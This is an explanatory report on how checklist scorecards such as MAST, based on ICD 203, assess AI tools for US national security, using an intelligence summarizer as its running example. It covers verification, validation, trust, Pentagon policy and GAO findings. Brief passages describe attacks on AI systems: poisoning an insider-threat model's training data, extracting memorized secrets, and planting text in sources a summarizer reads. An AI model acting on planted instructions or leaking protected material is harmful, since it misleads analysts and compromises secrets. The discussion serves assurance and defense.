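# Checklist-based scorecards for assuring AI systems in national security: what they can verify and what they cannot

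## What an AI scorecard is and what it means to verify, validate and certify

An AI scorecard is a document that rates an AI system against a fixed list of criteria, so that a buyer, user or certifying body can judge whether to rely on the system. The best-documented example in national security is the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST). People from the US Air Force, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote it, taking its nine criteria from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the US rules for the quality of intelligence analysis.

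Suppose an intelligence analyst has thousands of reports to read, and a supplier offers a tool that sorts them into topics, gives each topic a title and writes a summary. In *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) used a similar scenario to ask what the system or its developers could do to increase the analyst's trust in the output. The analyst's harder decision is whether to put the summary into an assessment that a general will act on. If the summarizer leaves out the one report that contradicts the rest, nobody who has read only the summary will notice. In *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards*, Blasch, Sung and colleagues (2019) warned that techniques for summarizing many documents were not very repeatable and that users should check the sources. The models of 2026 summarize far better than those of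 2019, but a full check still means reading the reports, which is the work the analyst hoped to avoid.

Agencies are in a hurry to adopt such tools. The cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency expects AI to do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in mid-2026 that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 orders national security agencies to speed up adoption. *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*, from the digital-policy project CADE, lists the memorandum's four pillars as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

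### The terms, applied to the summarizer

A checklist is a fixed list of items, each of which an assessor marks as met or not met. MTSI's *AAIRAF Assessor Checklist v5.3* (2025), from a US defense contractor, fits this definition closely. One item covers whether an organization gives AI security enough money, staff and technology. The assessor enters Y, N, P (presumably for partly met) or NA, next to a column for notes and evidence. A scorecard uses grades instead of these marks, and sometimes adds them up. MAST often calls itself a checklist, but it has grades from 0 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent"), so it counts here as a scorecard. A criterion is one item on the scorecard, with a description of what each grade requires.

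Compliance means meeting the written requirements of a standard. If the standard requires a datasheet on the summarizer's training data and the supplier delivers one, the summarizer complies on that point. Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under stated conditions over a stated period. To interpret "the summarizer is 98 percent reliable", a reader needs to know which reports, languages and months the figure covers, and who decided whether a summary was correct. A system can comply and still be unreliable, because a supplier can write an excellent datasheet for a tool that attributes a third of its claims to the wrong source.

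Verification and validation are the terms people most often confuse. In their 2019 paper, Blasch and colleagues define verification as determining whether a product complies with a regulation, requirement or specification, and validation as assuring that it satisfies the customer's requirements. They describe verification as virtual testing with internal customers, and validation as live testing with external customers, typically in the field. On a nine-level scale of technical maturity, they put verification at level 4, where engineers test a component in a simulated environment, and validation at level 9, where the system is used in mission operations.

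Suppose the summarizer's specification requires every sentence to link to a source report and allows no more than 2 wrong links in 100. To verify the tool, engineers run it on reports whose contents they know and count the wrong links. To validate it, analysts use it on their own incoming reports for some weeks, and someone examines the quality of their assessments. The tool could pass verification but fail validation, perhaps because these analysts most need to see where reports contradict each other and the specification never mentioned contradictions.

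Certification is a formal statement by a named body that something meets a named standard. The body is accountable for that statement, but a certificate is only as demanding as its standard. An authorization to operate, by contrast, is an official's decision to accept a system's remaining risk and let it run. The official may know about faults in the summarizer and authorize it anyway, because the analysts would otherwise read only one report in fifty. The Pentagon makes these decisions under its Risk Management Framework, which DoD's *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide* adapts to AI. Because the guide covers cybersecurity, an official could correctly conclude that the summarizer poses no unacceptable danger to the network and still know very little about the quality of its summaries.

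Not everyone uses these words the same way. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), a study from the nonprofit research organization MITRE, identified about 50 documents that set out a scheme for AI assurance. MITRE defines assurance as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life cycle. The definitions in the other frameworks were often missing, or conflicted with each other or with established usage. An official who finds "validated" on a form has to find out whose definition the assessor used.

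### Three questions behind one grade

A scorecard may grade an AI system on whether its paperwork exists, whether it met a specification in a test, or whether it will work on the mission. An assessor can check for the paperwork in an afternoon. A test takes longer and needs examples with known answers. Before the mission, nobody can be sure the system will work, though a good trial under realistic conditions reduces the uncertainty.

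MAST's scale concerns disclosure at the low end and quality at the high end. Blasch and colleagues give a 0 to a system that does not provide the information to meet the ICD 203 standard and a 3 to one that can meet it. In their worked example, a summarizer earns a "good" for separating its own conclusions from the underlying reports. It earns the grade partly because it states how many reports lie behind a summary and links to them, and partly because of the documents that come with it: a datasheet on the data, a model card describing the model and its assumptions, and a factsheet stating its purpose. Blasch and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria measure capabilities, while others refer to supplementary information or to things that the user or the data's owner should do.

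The paper then makes a larger claim, that a new user who sees a scorecard with most of the ratings certified could reasonably trust the tool to meet the user's needs. It contains little evidence that paperwork and test results can show whether a tool will serve the mission. Its three sample scorecards, which it calls notional, grade existing tools based on earlier published accounts of user testing. The paper also lets the end user decide what level of performance is acceptable, which is sensible but leaves the hardest judgment to the analyst who wanted help with it.

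### Trust and trustworthiness

The analyst in the scenario is supposed to end up trusting the summarizer more, which is a separate matter from whether the summarizer deserves that trust. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), written for people who test military systems, treats trustworthiness as a property of the thing trusted and trust as a state of mind in the person who trusts. It defines trust as giving someone or something power over some of your own goals, in the belief that you could not have accomplished them better alone.

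On this account, a user needs calibrated trust, meaning as much trust as the system merits and no more. An analyst who trusts the summarizer too little wastes time rereading everything, and one who trusts it too much passes on its mistakes. Razin and Alexander point out that vendors generally have an interest in maximizing trust. They also cite research suggesting that signs of transparency can reassure users whether or not the transparency is real. This is a problem for any scorecard that rewards documentation, because a datasheet can raise an analyst's trust even if the analyst never opens it.

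Trustworthiness also depends on the task. A summarizer might be reliable enough for a morning digest of foreign newspapers but not for warning of an imminent attack, where one omission could be fatal. A single grade with no stated use cannot distinguish these cases.

Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* that some practitioners equate a user's high trust with a trustworthy technology, although most specialists take care not to. Their experiments linked higher MAST ratings to greater trust but left the connection with trustworthiness open.

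### Where MAST came from

MAST grew out of the Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program, in which US government analysts and people from private organizations spend some months on a joint study. DHS's intelligence office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence run the program. Its first report on the subject, *AI Using Standards to Mitigate Risks* (2018), is undated, but two other documents date it to 2018. ASIS's *2018 Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program* (2018), a notice from an association of security professionals, lists the topic among that year's nine and schedules the presentation of results for 26 July 2018. NISO's *Federal AI Standards Resources* (2019), a reading list from a US standards organization, lists the report as a "2018 DHS Report".

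The nine-member team, co-led by one person from DHS and one from the Defense Intelligence Agency, interviewed people at 19 organizations, of which seven were public bodies and twelve were companies or academic institutions. It studied only decision support, meaning AI that helps a person decide, because such systems were common in defense. The team thought standards served several purposes, including setting uniform requirements and revealing deviation from a baseline. It expected the main challenge to be getting public and private organizations with different incentives to agree on specific standards.

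The report listed speed benchmarks for machine learning, public challenges with shared data sets, and the government's accuracy tests for face recognition as starting points. It also suggested updating existing standards unrelated to AI, such as ICD 203, and the next team took up that suggestion. While benchmarks measure performance, ICD 203 is a guide to judging whether an analysis is well sourced, well argued and clear about its uncertainty, so MAST has the same emphasis.

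The second team finished its report, the Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program's *AI Phase II*, in 2019. Salehi and colleagues cite it under a longer title that ends in "MAST Checklist", and *PADTHAI-MM* (Kim, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) also credits the 2019 program group with devising the scorecard. In November 2019, Blasch, Sung, Nguyen and two colleagues presented a related paper at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It applied ICD 203 to language tools and proposed a product label modeled on food labels. At the AAAI symposium a year later, Blasch, Sung and Nguyen presented MAST with three sample scorecards. Both papers state that the views in them are not necessarily official policy, so MAST began as a proposal that no agency had to follow.

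In their 2019 proposal, Blasch and colleagues write that a standard rests on compliance and on agreement through policy, which requires stakeholders to accept it. They add that consistency in testing "might only exist across a standard data set". They compare such a data set to the imaging industry's color charts, which let people compare cameras by photographing the same chart. If two agencies test the summarizer on their own reports, their scores can't be compared. If both use one shared collection, the scores become comparable, but they describe performance on that collection, which may look little like either agency's daily traffic.

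### Why national security makes assurance harder

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. The reports that would best test the summarizer are classified, so the supplier and any outside assessor may never see them. Blasch and colleagues describe a balance between the "need to know" and the "need to share", and note that security, ownership and cost all limit the data available for analysis. The 2018 team wrote that full transparency about algorithms would defeat many security goals, and that restricting knowledge of how a system works is itself a defense. MAST gives higher scores for disclosure, so in this field somebody has to decide who may receive the disclosed information.

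Adversaries respond to whatever an agency deploys. The scenarios in *AI Using Standards to Mitigate Risks* cover three kinds of attack. In the first, an attacker alters what the system sees, as when researchers put stickers on a stop sign and a vehicle's detector classified it as a 45 mph sign. In the second, an attacker extracts secrets that a language model has memorized from its training data. In the third, an attacker corrupts the training data of a system that looks for insider threats, so that a spy's behavior passes as normal. An adversary who knew which channels the summarizer reads could also plant text there. A test result describes how a system handled the inputs that existed on the day of the test, and a hostile intelligence service has a strong incentive to change those inputs.

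Rare events are also hard to test for. Razin and Alexander give the example of the Patriot, a US missile defense system with an automatic mode. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its testing against aircraft consisted of a few intercept flights, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features absent from the tests. The Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. The operators had the time and the means to stop both engagements, but they had been trained to trust the system.

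Suppose a system misidentifies a friendly aircraft on average once in 10,000 flights, with each flight independent of the others. The chance of seeing no errors in 300 test flights is (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰, or about 97 percent. Over 20,000 wartime flights, the same system would make about two such errors. A record of 300 error-free test flights is therefore little evidence that the system lacks this fault, and real operations add conditions that the tests never included.

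Finally, suppliers hold back details about their systems. The 2018 team found that data and software are often hard to share because they are proprietary. This problem may become more common under the 2026 memorandum, which tells agencies to adapt commercial and open-source systems where appropriate. An agency that buys a summarizer built on a commercial model may have to grade the summarizer's sourcing without knowing what the developer trained the model on. The team left open whether the developer or the organization using such a system should define its performance standards.

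## Agreeing on the standard the scorecard measures against

The people who will rely on a grade must agree on what it measures before anyone can award it. In US defense, they usually start from a principle. In February 2020, the Department of Defense (DoD) adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Few people object to reliable AI, but two assessors can still give the same system different grades because the principle doesn't specify what to examine or how much is enough.

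### Turning "reliable" into an item

Turning a principle into a scorable item takes four steps. Someone states the principle, derives from it a requirement that a particular system could fail to meet, names the evidence an assessor must see, and describes what evidence earns each grade.

Suppose the only question on the scorecard is "Is the summarizer reliable?", graded from 0 to 3. Two assessors could both read the question correctly and still give different grades. One might give the tool a 3 because it has not crashed in six months, while the other gives it a 1 because several of its summaries cite the wrong report.

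The full wording of the 2020 principle calls for AI with explicit, well-defined uses, and for its safety, security and effectiveness to be tested within those uses throughout its life. An assessor can therefore insist on a written use and a test, but the principle doesn't specify how well the system must do in that test. DoD also made a policy decision when it chose its principles. It could have included speed or cost, and no experiment would have shown that choice to be wrong.

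The agency might write the requirement by making the earlier limit on wrong links more precise: "On this desk's daily English-language reports, no more than 2 in 100 summary sentences link to a report that does not support them." It might add that the agency repeats the test every 90 days and after each change of model. Writing this requirement involves choosing the use, the kind of error that counts and the limit. Measurement can inform the limit. For example, the agency could measure how often its own analysts cite the wrong report and set the limit at that rate. But matching the staff's error rate is also a choice, and a desk that warns of attacks might reasonably want a stricter limit.

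The evidence would be a test record that gives the date and the model version. Someone outside the supplier draws 500 sentences at random from the past month's summaries. Two readers check each link without seeing each other's answers, and a third settles their disagreements. The agency has to decide who may see the reports, who pays the readers and how much doubt to accept.

That last decision is only partly technical. Suppose the readers find 10 wrong links in the 500 sentences, or 2 percent. One buyer accepts the tool because it stayed within the limit. Another wants stronger evidence that the long-run rate is below 2 percent and allows only 4 wrong links, because a tool with a true rate of 2 percent would do that well by luck less than 3 percent of the time. If errors are independent, the lenient rule passes a tool with a true rate of 3 percent about one time in nine, while the strict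 rule rejects a tool with a true rate of 1 percent more than half the time. The agency can calculate both risks, but it must choose which one to bear or pay for a larger sample.

The last step is to describe the grades:

| Grade | What the assessor must find in the file |
|---|---|
| 0 | No written use, or no test of the current version on that use in the past 90 days |
| 1 | Such a test, with more than 10 wrong links in 500 sentences |
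| 2 | Such a test, with 5 to 10 wrong links |
| 3 | Such a test, with 4 wrong links or fewer |

Two assessors with the same file should now nearly always agree, because each grade depends on a date, a version number and a count. The readers now make the difficult judgment, which is whether a report supports a sentence. The test record should therefore include how often the two readers disagreed. If they differed on 60 sentences out of 500, the difference between 4 and 5 wrong links means very little.

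The grades in the table also reflect policy choices. A summarizer with 100 wrong links gets a 1 and an untested one gets a 0, so the scale rewards disclosure before quality, as MAST's does. An agency that considers a failed test worse than a missing one would have to reorder the grades. An agency would also have to decide which grade each use requires, perhaps a 2 for the morning digest and a 3 for anything that goes to a commander.

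An item narrow enough for the assessors to agree on covers much less than the principle. A summary that leaves out the one dissenting report can still score a 3, because every sentence in it has a correct link. Omissions, security and safety each need a separate item. Somebody has to decide when to stop adding items, and they usually stop because the assessors have run out of time.

### Who has to agree

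Analysts know which errors hurt them. The developer knows what the model can do and what records exist, but also wants checklist items that its product will pass. Contracting officers need wording they can enforce. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, need a record they can still understand years later.

Security officers have a separate interest in preventing leaks. An AI tool may have access to sources that its user lacks permission to read, and its summary may reveal what is in them, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. The reliability item above would miss such a leak, because a sentence that reveals protected material can still have a correct link.

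Without a central decision on these matters, each office makes its own. DoD OIG, the Pentagon's inspector general, found in 2024 that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads AI policy for the department, was late in producing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out its AI strategy. The delay left other offices unsure of the CDAO's role and caused confusion between it and the department's Chief Information Officer. A supplier could then get two different answers about whose requirements its scorecard should reflect.

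Buyers and developers can also disagree about what a system may be used for. Anthropic sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. On 13 October, the company asked the full court to rehear its challenge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A reliability grade could not have resolved this dispute, because both sides could accept the same test results and still disagree about permitted uses.

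### How the Pentagon's standard has moved since 2020

In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense reaffirmed the ethical principles and added six "tenets" for putting them into practice, including governance, warfighter trust and validating requirements. The department calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "responsible AI." Its 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway divided the work into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to particular offices. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes the arrangement as federated. The CDAO writes the guidance, and the components (the military services and defense agencies) carry it out and find the staff and money themselves.

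For the summarizer's scorecard, the Pathway would mostly add items about the organization that runs the tool. An assessor could ask whether the component has appointed a Responsible AI lead, which was one of the first lines of effort the department completed. A plain checklist works well for this question because the answer is yes or no. The tenet on requirements would justify a more useful item on who approved the limit of 2 wrong links in 100 and why.

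In November 2023 the department issued a new strategy for data, analytics and AI, which replaced its 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy. According to GAO, the CDAO later set up a yearly review of whether to revise the new strategy. A scorecard written under the earlier documents would need a stronger item on data quality. Under the 2023 strategy, components also assess their own maturity levels and implement the strategy accordingly, so two components could both follow it and still hold the same product to different standards.

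Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy changed more. As GAO summarizes it, Hegseth called for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing, set new development timelines and ordered metrics for how new AI capabilities affect the mission. The strategy made model objectivity a primary procurement criterion and said Responsible AI should use models free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. GAO describes this last change as having "clarified" Responsible AI, but the 2022 Pathway had presented a different idea, that Responsible AI would build trust and so speed adoption.

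The usage provision can reverse the grade on an existing item. Many suppliers document the uses they advise against or forbid, and a scorecard that rewards disclosure would give them credit for it. Under the January strategy, some of the same text counts against them. These documents often mix license conditions, such as "Do not use this model for surveillance," with warnings about what the model can do, such as "We have not tested this model on Arabic." An assessor who applies the new policy carelessly could penalize both, and suppliers would learn to leave the warnings out. The remedy is to split the item into one grade for license terms, which follows the new policy, and another for disclosing known weaknesses, which should stay as it was.

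The reliability item would not change, because a license restriction does not affect how many links are wrong. But if a supplier retrains the model to remove its refusals, the agency has a new version, and under the table above the grade falls to 0 until someone tests that version. The order for mission metrics would also add an item, which would be the most valuable on the scorecard and the hardest to measure. It might measure whether analysts produce better assessments with the tool than without it.

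### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO asked ten components about one AI use each, and their answers show that the Responsible AI tenets had been applied unevenly. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that in four of the ten cases, respondents said no requirement for the system matched the tenets. Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six had identified operational risks and four had not.

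The components had made more progress on oversight bodies than on the requirements. Nine had established such bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps toward actual oversight activities. A checklist that covered only whether an oversight body existed would therefore have given the group a higher score than one that covered what the body did.

GAO cautions against generalizing from the ten cases, which are a small sample. CDAO officials counted 378 AI uses in February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher. The components answered the survey between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's strategy, so their answers cannot show its effects.

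The department had little central capacity for AI oversight. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. A 2023 memo had authorized the ten, including one for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. In April 2026, 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete, four years after the department drew them up. The department had also cut its operational test office by more than half, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, so that office had less help to offer.

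The Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that they had run into problems during that period that collaboration would have helped with. Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force, for instance, had trouble learning what other components were doing while it built its own governance structure. The council has met again since, but it has no charter that sets its responsibilities or how often it meets. GAO recommended that the department write one and deal with the staffing problem. The department agreed to both recommendations by email, but GAO still lists them as open.

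Bot Mutiny describes two survey answers that affect how to write a scorecard item. A Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. If an item requires output from those tools, a classified summarizer scores 0 for reasons unrelated to its quality, so the item needs a "not applicable" mark or another way to supply the same evidence. An Air Force respondent said that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A low grade is appropriate in this case because the buyer is missing that information. The remedy is to ask for it in the contract, before paying the supplier.

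GAO's findings support adding an item on monitoring, though they do not require rewording the reliability item. The new item would name the person responsible and state the error rate at which the agency suspends the tool. The Cipher Brief article similarly calls for clear thresholds for pausing, updating, restricting or removing a tool.

### The procurement memo on truth-seeking and neutrality

A week after GAO's report, the Pentagon gave its buyers a new set of criteria. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo from John Tenaglia, the department's head of contracting policy, that applies President Trump's 2025 order on "Preventing Woke AI" to defense purchases. The order covers large language models, so it would apply to most summarizers but not to a system that only recognizes targets in images. Compliance is mandatory, but components may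 adapt the language of the memo's three templates to the context and risk of each purchase. One template helps the office that needs the system choose transparency requirements, and the other two contain wording for the solicitation and the contract.

The order's truth-seeking requirement is fairly easy to turn into checklist items. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". An assessor could give the summarizer 100 sets of reports, each with reports that contradict each other on a known point, and count how many summaries mention the contradiction. MAST already covers uncertainty because ICD 203 does, so this item would become contractually binding without needing a new definition.

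Neutrality is harder to assess. The order forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. An assessor cannot tell from a summary what the developer intended, and would have to rely on the developer's documents, such as its instructions to the model and its training guidelines, or on a substitute test. For example, an agency could give the model pairs of reports that are identical except for the politician's party and compare the summaries. Someone would still have to choose the pairs and decide how much difference is acceptable.

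The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. Another administration could name something else, and a model that had passed would then fail without having changed. Neutrality is still a reasonable requirement for an intelligence tool, since a summarizer that favored one party would be a bad one. But the scorecard should record the test pairs and the counts, so that a later reader can see what "neutral" meant when the assessor awarded the grade.

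Tenaglia's attachment also acknowledges that the buyer needs enough information to judge compliance, and that suppliers closer to the original developer will generally have more of it. A small company that builds a good summarizer on somebody else's model may therefore score worse on documentation than the model's developer would with an inferior product. And because each component may tailor the templates, two commands may call their models "compliant" after asking different questions.

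### Who sets the standard

Intelligence agencies may have a different source of criteria, because the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for an intelligence community standard on AI assurance. Before using MAST, an agency should ask the Office of the Director of National Intelligence whether such a standard is in force and, if so, which version. A binding standard would take precedence over MAST, which began as a proposal. It could also cover matters such as retesting after a model update, which fall outside ICD 203 because that directive was written for human analysts.

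For the most capable models, Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gives much of the standard-setting to security agencies. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The scheme is voluntary for developers, and Alston Privacy's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* says the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licenses or permits for AI models.

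Mingyan Liu, writing in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model and no criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's national security center or MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. Liu thinks the centers would be more independent than most evaluators because their funding doesn't come from developers, but they do depend on the Pentagon for money, so they might find errors in a benchmark more readily than they would challenge the agency that ordered it.

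There is a reasonable argument for keeping such a benchmark secret, since attackers could learn from it and developers could train their models to do well on it. But a buyer cannot interpret a result without knowing the threshold. The order also concerns the ability to carry out cyber operations, not reliability. If the summarizer runs on a covered frontier model, its scorecard might gain an item on security precautions, but its reliability grade should not change.

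Companies got a larger role on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the heads of six firms (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) concluded the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) characterizes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference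 to possible future laws.

An assessor could turn the four layers into four yes-or-no items within minutes. The assessor would find it harder to judge whether an outside auditor's approval deserves any weight, because the auditor has to decide whether the controls work, and the companies have not yet agreed on what that means. If the companies write the standard, a good audit result will show that a company met a standard it helped write.

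Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects the six companies to form a self-regulatory organization, as US securities firms have done. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen predicts that they would focus on whether AI can develop itself, its cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and how controllable it is. National security agencies would care more about whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would care more about leaks of personal data. Nguyen therefore wants a national laboratory or a similar center to bring the security agencies' priorities into the process, and membership opened to government laboratories, public-interest groups and companies that deploy AI. If the six companies ignored these members' advice, the members could object publicly or go to a government overseer.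 This seems the most practical of the proposals, because it gives users a way to challenge a standard that someone else controls.

The Super Intelligence Force, the task force charged with putting the accord into effect, adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at its first official meeting the task force commissioned a study of AI risks, including "model control and accountability", and did not discuss new laws or rules. It plans to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The list does not include the analysts and soldiers who would use the systems, although the task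 force's chair, the director of national intelligence, can easily ask them.

### Fast policy or stable criteria

The argument for changing policy quickly is that the technology and the adversaries change quickly. A scorecard fixed in 2020 would probably have had no item for hostile instructions hidden in a report, because few tools then could have followed them. A fixed list can also keep a bad criterion for years because everyone has learned to pass it. Rivals are investing heavily in military AI, and an agency that waits for perfect criteria before adopting AI tools leaves its analysts with more reading than they can finish. Flexible wording also lets a component set lower requirements for a cafeteria chatbot than for a targeting aid.

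Stable criteria let officials compare a tool's results from year to year. Suppose the summarizer makes 20 wrong links in 500 sentences, or 4 in 100, both this year and next, while a new policy raises the limit from 2 in 100 to 5. The tool goes from failing to passing, and an official who sees only the grades will believe that it improved. Suppliers also need stability, because a company that spends a year gathering evidence for an item will be slower to do so again if the item disappears before anyone reads the result. Frequent changes also use up the time of the people who interpret the criteria, and the Pentagon's oversight office had three such people.

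Most of this conflict goes away if an agency separates the measurement from the decision. It can keep the kind of error, the sampling method and the rules for readers the same for several years, and change the acceptable error rate and the grade required for each use whenever policy changes. Each scorecard would include a version number and the raw counts as well as the grades, so that an assessor could quickly regrade last year's systems under this year's limits. The agency would add new items for new threats and report them separately until it had a year or two of results.

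This won't work for a criterion like neutrality, where the policy determines what the assessor counts and a new policy may require a new test. It also requires someone to keep the versions and decide when a change is large enough to need a new version number. In the Pentagon, the obvious candidate for that job is the working council, once it has a charter.

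## Scoring a system on the nine intelligence standards

ICD 203, the source of MAST's criteria, has changed far less than the Pentagon's AI policies. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the US intelligence community's website, the standards date from 2007, and the director of national intelligence approved revisions in January 2015 and June 2023. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the directive as *Analytic Standards* (2015). Later amendments cover analysts' training and the ombuds, who hears complaints about biased analysis, and the amended text still contains the nine standards that MAST uses.

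Besides the nine standards, the directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. MAST has no separate items for these four requirements. The requirement to use all available sources matters a good deal for the summarizer, because its worst fault may be ignoring a report.

### What each standard becomes for a machine

MAST keeps the names of the nine standards but applies them to a system instead of a written report. Salehi, Ba and colleagues turned each standard into a question that a user can answer with a grade in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023). They also built two tools to go with the questions. READIT groups and summarizes reports for intelligence analysts, and Facewise compares a traveler's ID photo with a live photo. Each tool had one version designed to score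 high and another designed to score low, so the lists of features show what a good grade can be based on.

The directive's first standard, sourcing, requires analysts to identify the sources and methods behind a judgment and describe whatever affects their quality, such as a source's age, access, possible bias or intent to deceive. Under MAST, the assessor grades how well a system identifies the sources and methods behind its results. In the high-scoring version of READIT, users could open the original reports, read descriptions of where they came from and consult a datasheet on the training data. The low-scoring version showed only titles and summaries. An AI system has two kinds of source, the reports it reads and the data its developer trained it on. If the summarizer links every sentence to a report but comes with no information about its training data, the assessor has to combine a 3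 for the first and a 0 for the second into one grade.

Under the uncertainty standard, analysts state how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that estimate, and they explain why they are unsure. ODNI defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent. To avoid confusion, analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. A system does well on this item if it indicates its uncertainties and explains their basis. READIT did so with scores for how well a keyword fits a topic and how similar two topics are, but neither score is the probability that a summary is true. Facewise displayed a certainty from 0 to 100 percent, calculated from the measured difference between the two faces. Users will read that figure as a probability, which is correct only if the tool is right about nine times in ten when it displays 90 percent.

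The distinguishing standard requires analysts to keep intelligence information separate from their own assumptions and judgments, and to explain what follows if an assumption is wrong. A machine must separate derived results from underlying data, which READIT did by letting users read a summary alongside its source. For Facewise, however, the same researchers based the high grade on a feature that detects expired or altered identity documents, which is a different kind of distinguishing. Blasch, Bin and Liu (2021), in *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion*, adapted MAST to image classifiers and gave the item a third meaning. Their assessor checks whether the system separates collected data from rendered data, and human labels from machine labels.

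The standard on analysis of alternatives requires analysts to weigh other plausible explanations, especially when uncertainty is high or when an unlikely event would have grave effects. Analysts should also name the signs that would make each alternative more or less likely. The version for AI systems covers how well a system identifies and assesses plausible alternative results. READIT's designers met it with a button that reorders a chart so that similar topics appear together. That would give little help to an analyst trying to decide whether a troop movement is an exercise or an invasion. Facewise showed the probability that the faces matched and the probability that they did not. Both came directly from the confidence figure that already counted under uncertainty, so the system received credit on two items for the same number.

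Customer relevance requires analysts to tell policymakers something useful about an issue they face, including threats, prospects and opportunities for action. In MAST, the assessor instead grades how well the system gives its user information and insight. The summarizer's user is the analyst, while the customer is the general who reads the finished assessment. A tool that saves the analyst three hours a day could therefore reasonably get a 3 even if the general learns nothing new.

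The standard on logical argumentation changes more when it is applied to AI systems. A human analyst has to put a clear main message up front, support each judgment with evidence and coherent reasoning, and acknowledge significant contrary information. A summary that left out the dissenting report would fail that last requirement. In the version that Salehi and colleagues used, the assessor grades how well the system helps the user understand how it derived its results, and contrary information is no longer mentioned. A system can earn a good grade on this item with a datasheet on the model's design, even when its summary contradicts itself. Language models can also write a fluent explanation that does not match how they produced the answer.

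The consistency standard requires analysts to state whether a major judgment agrees with earlier ones and what new information or reasoning led to any change. Blasch and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a model could provide a timeline of its results on a topic. The version for image classifiers instead requires the same results from similar data, which is repeatability. The two meanings of consistency can conflict. If one decisive report is added to 500 old ones, the data are still similar, but a good summarizer should change its summary and point out the change.

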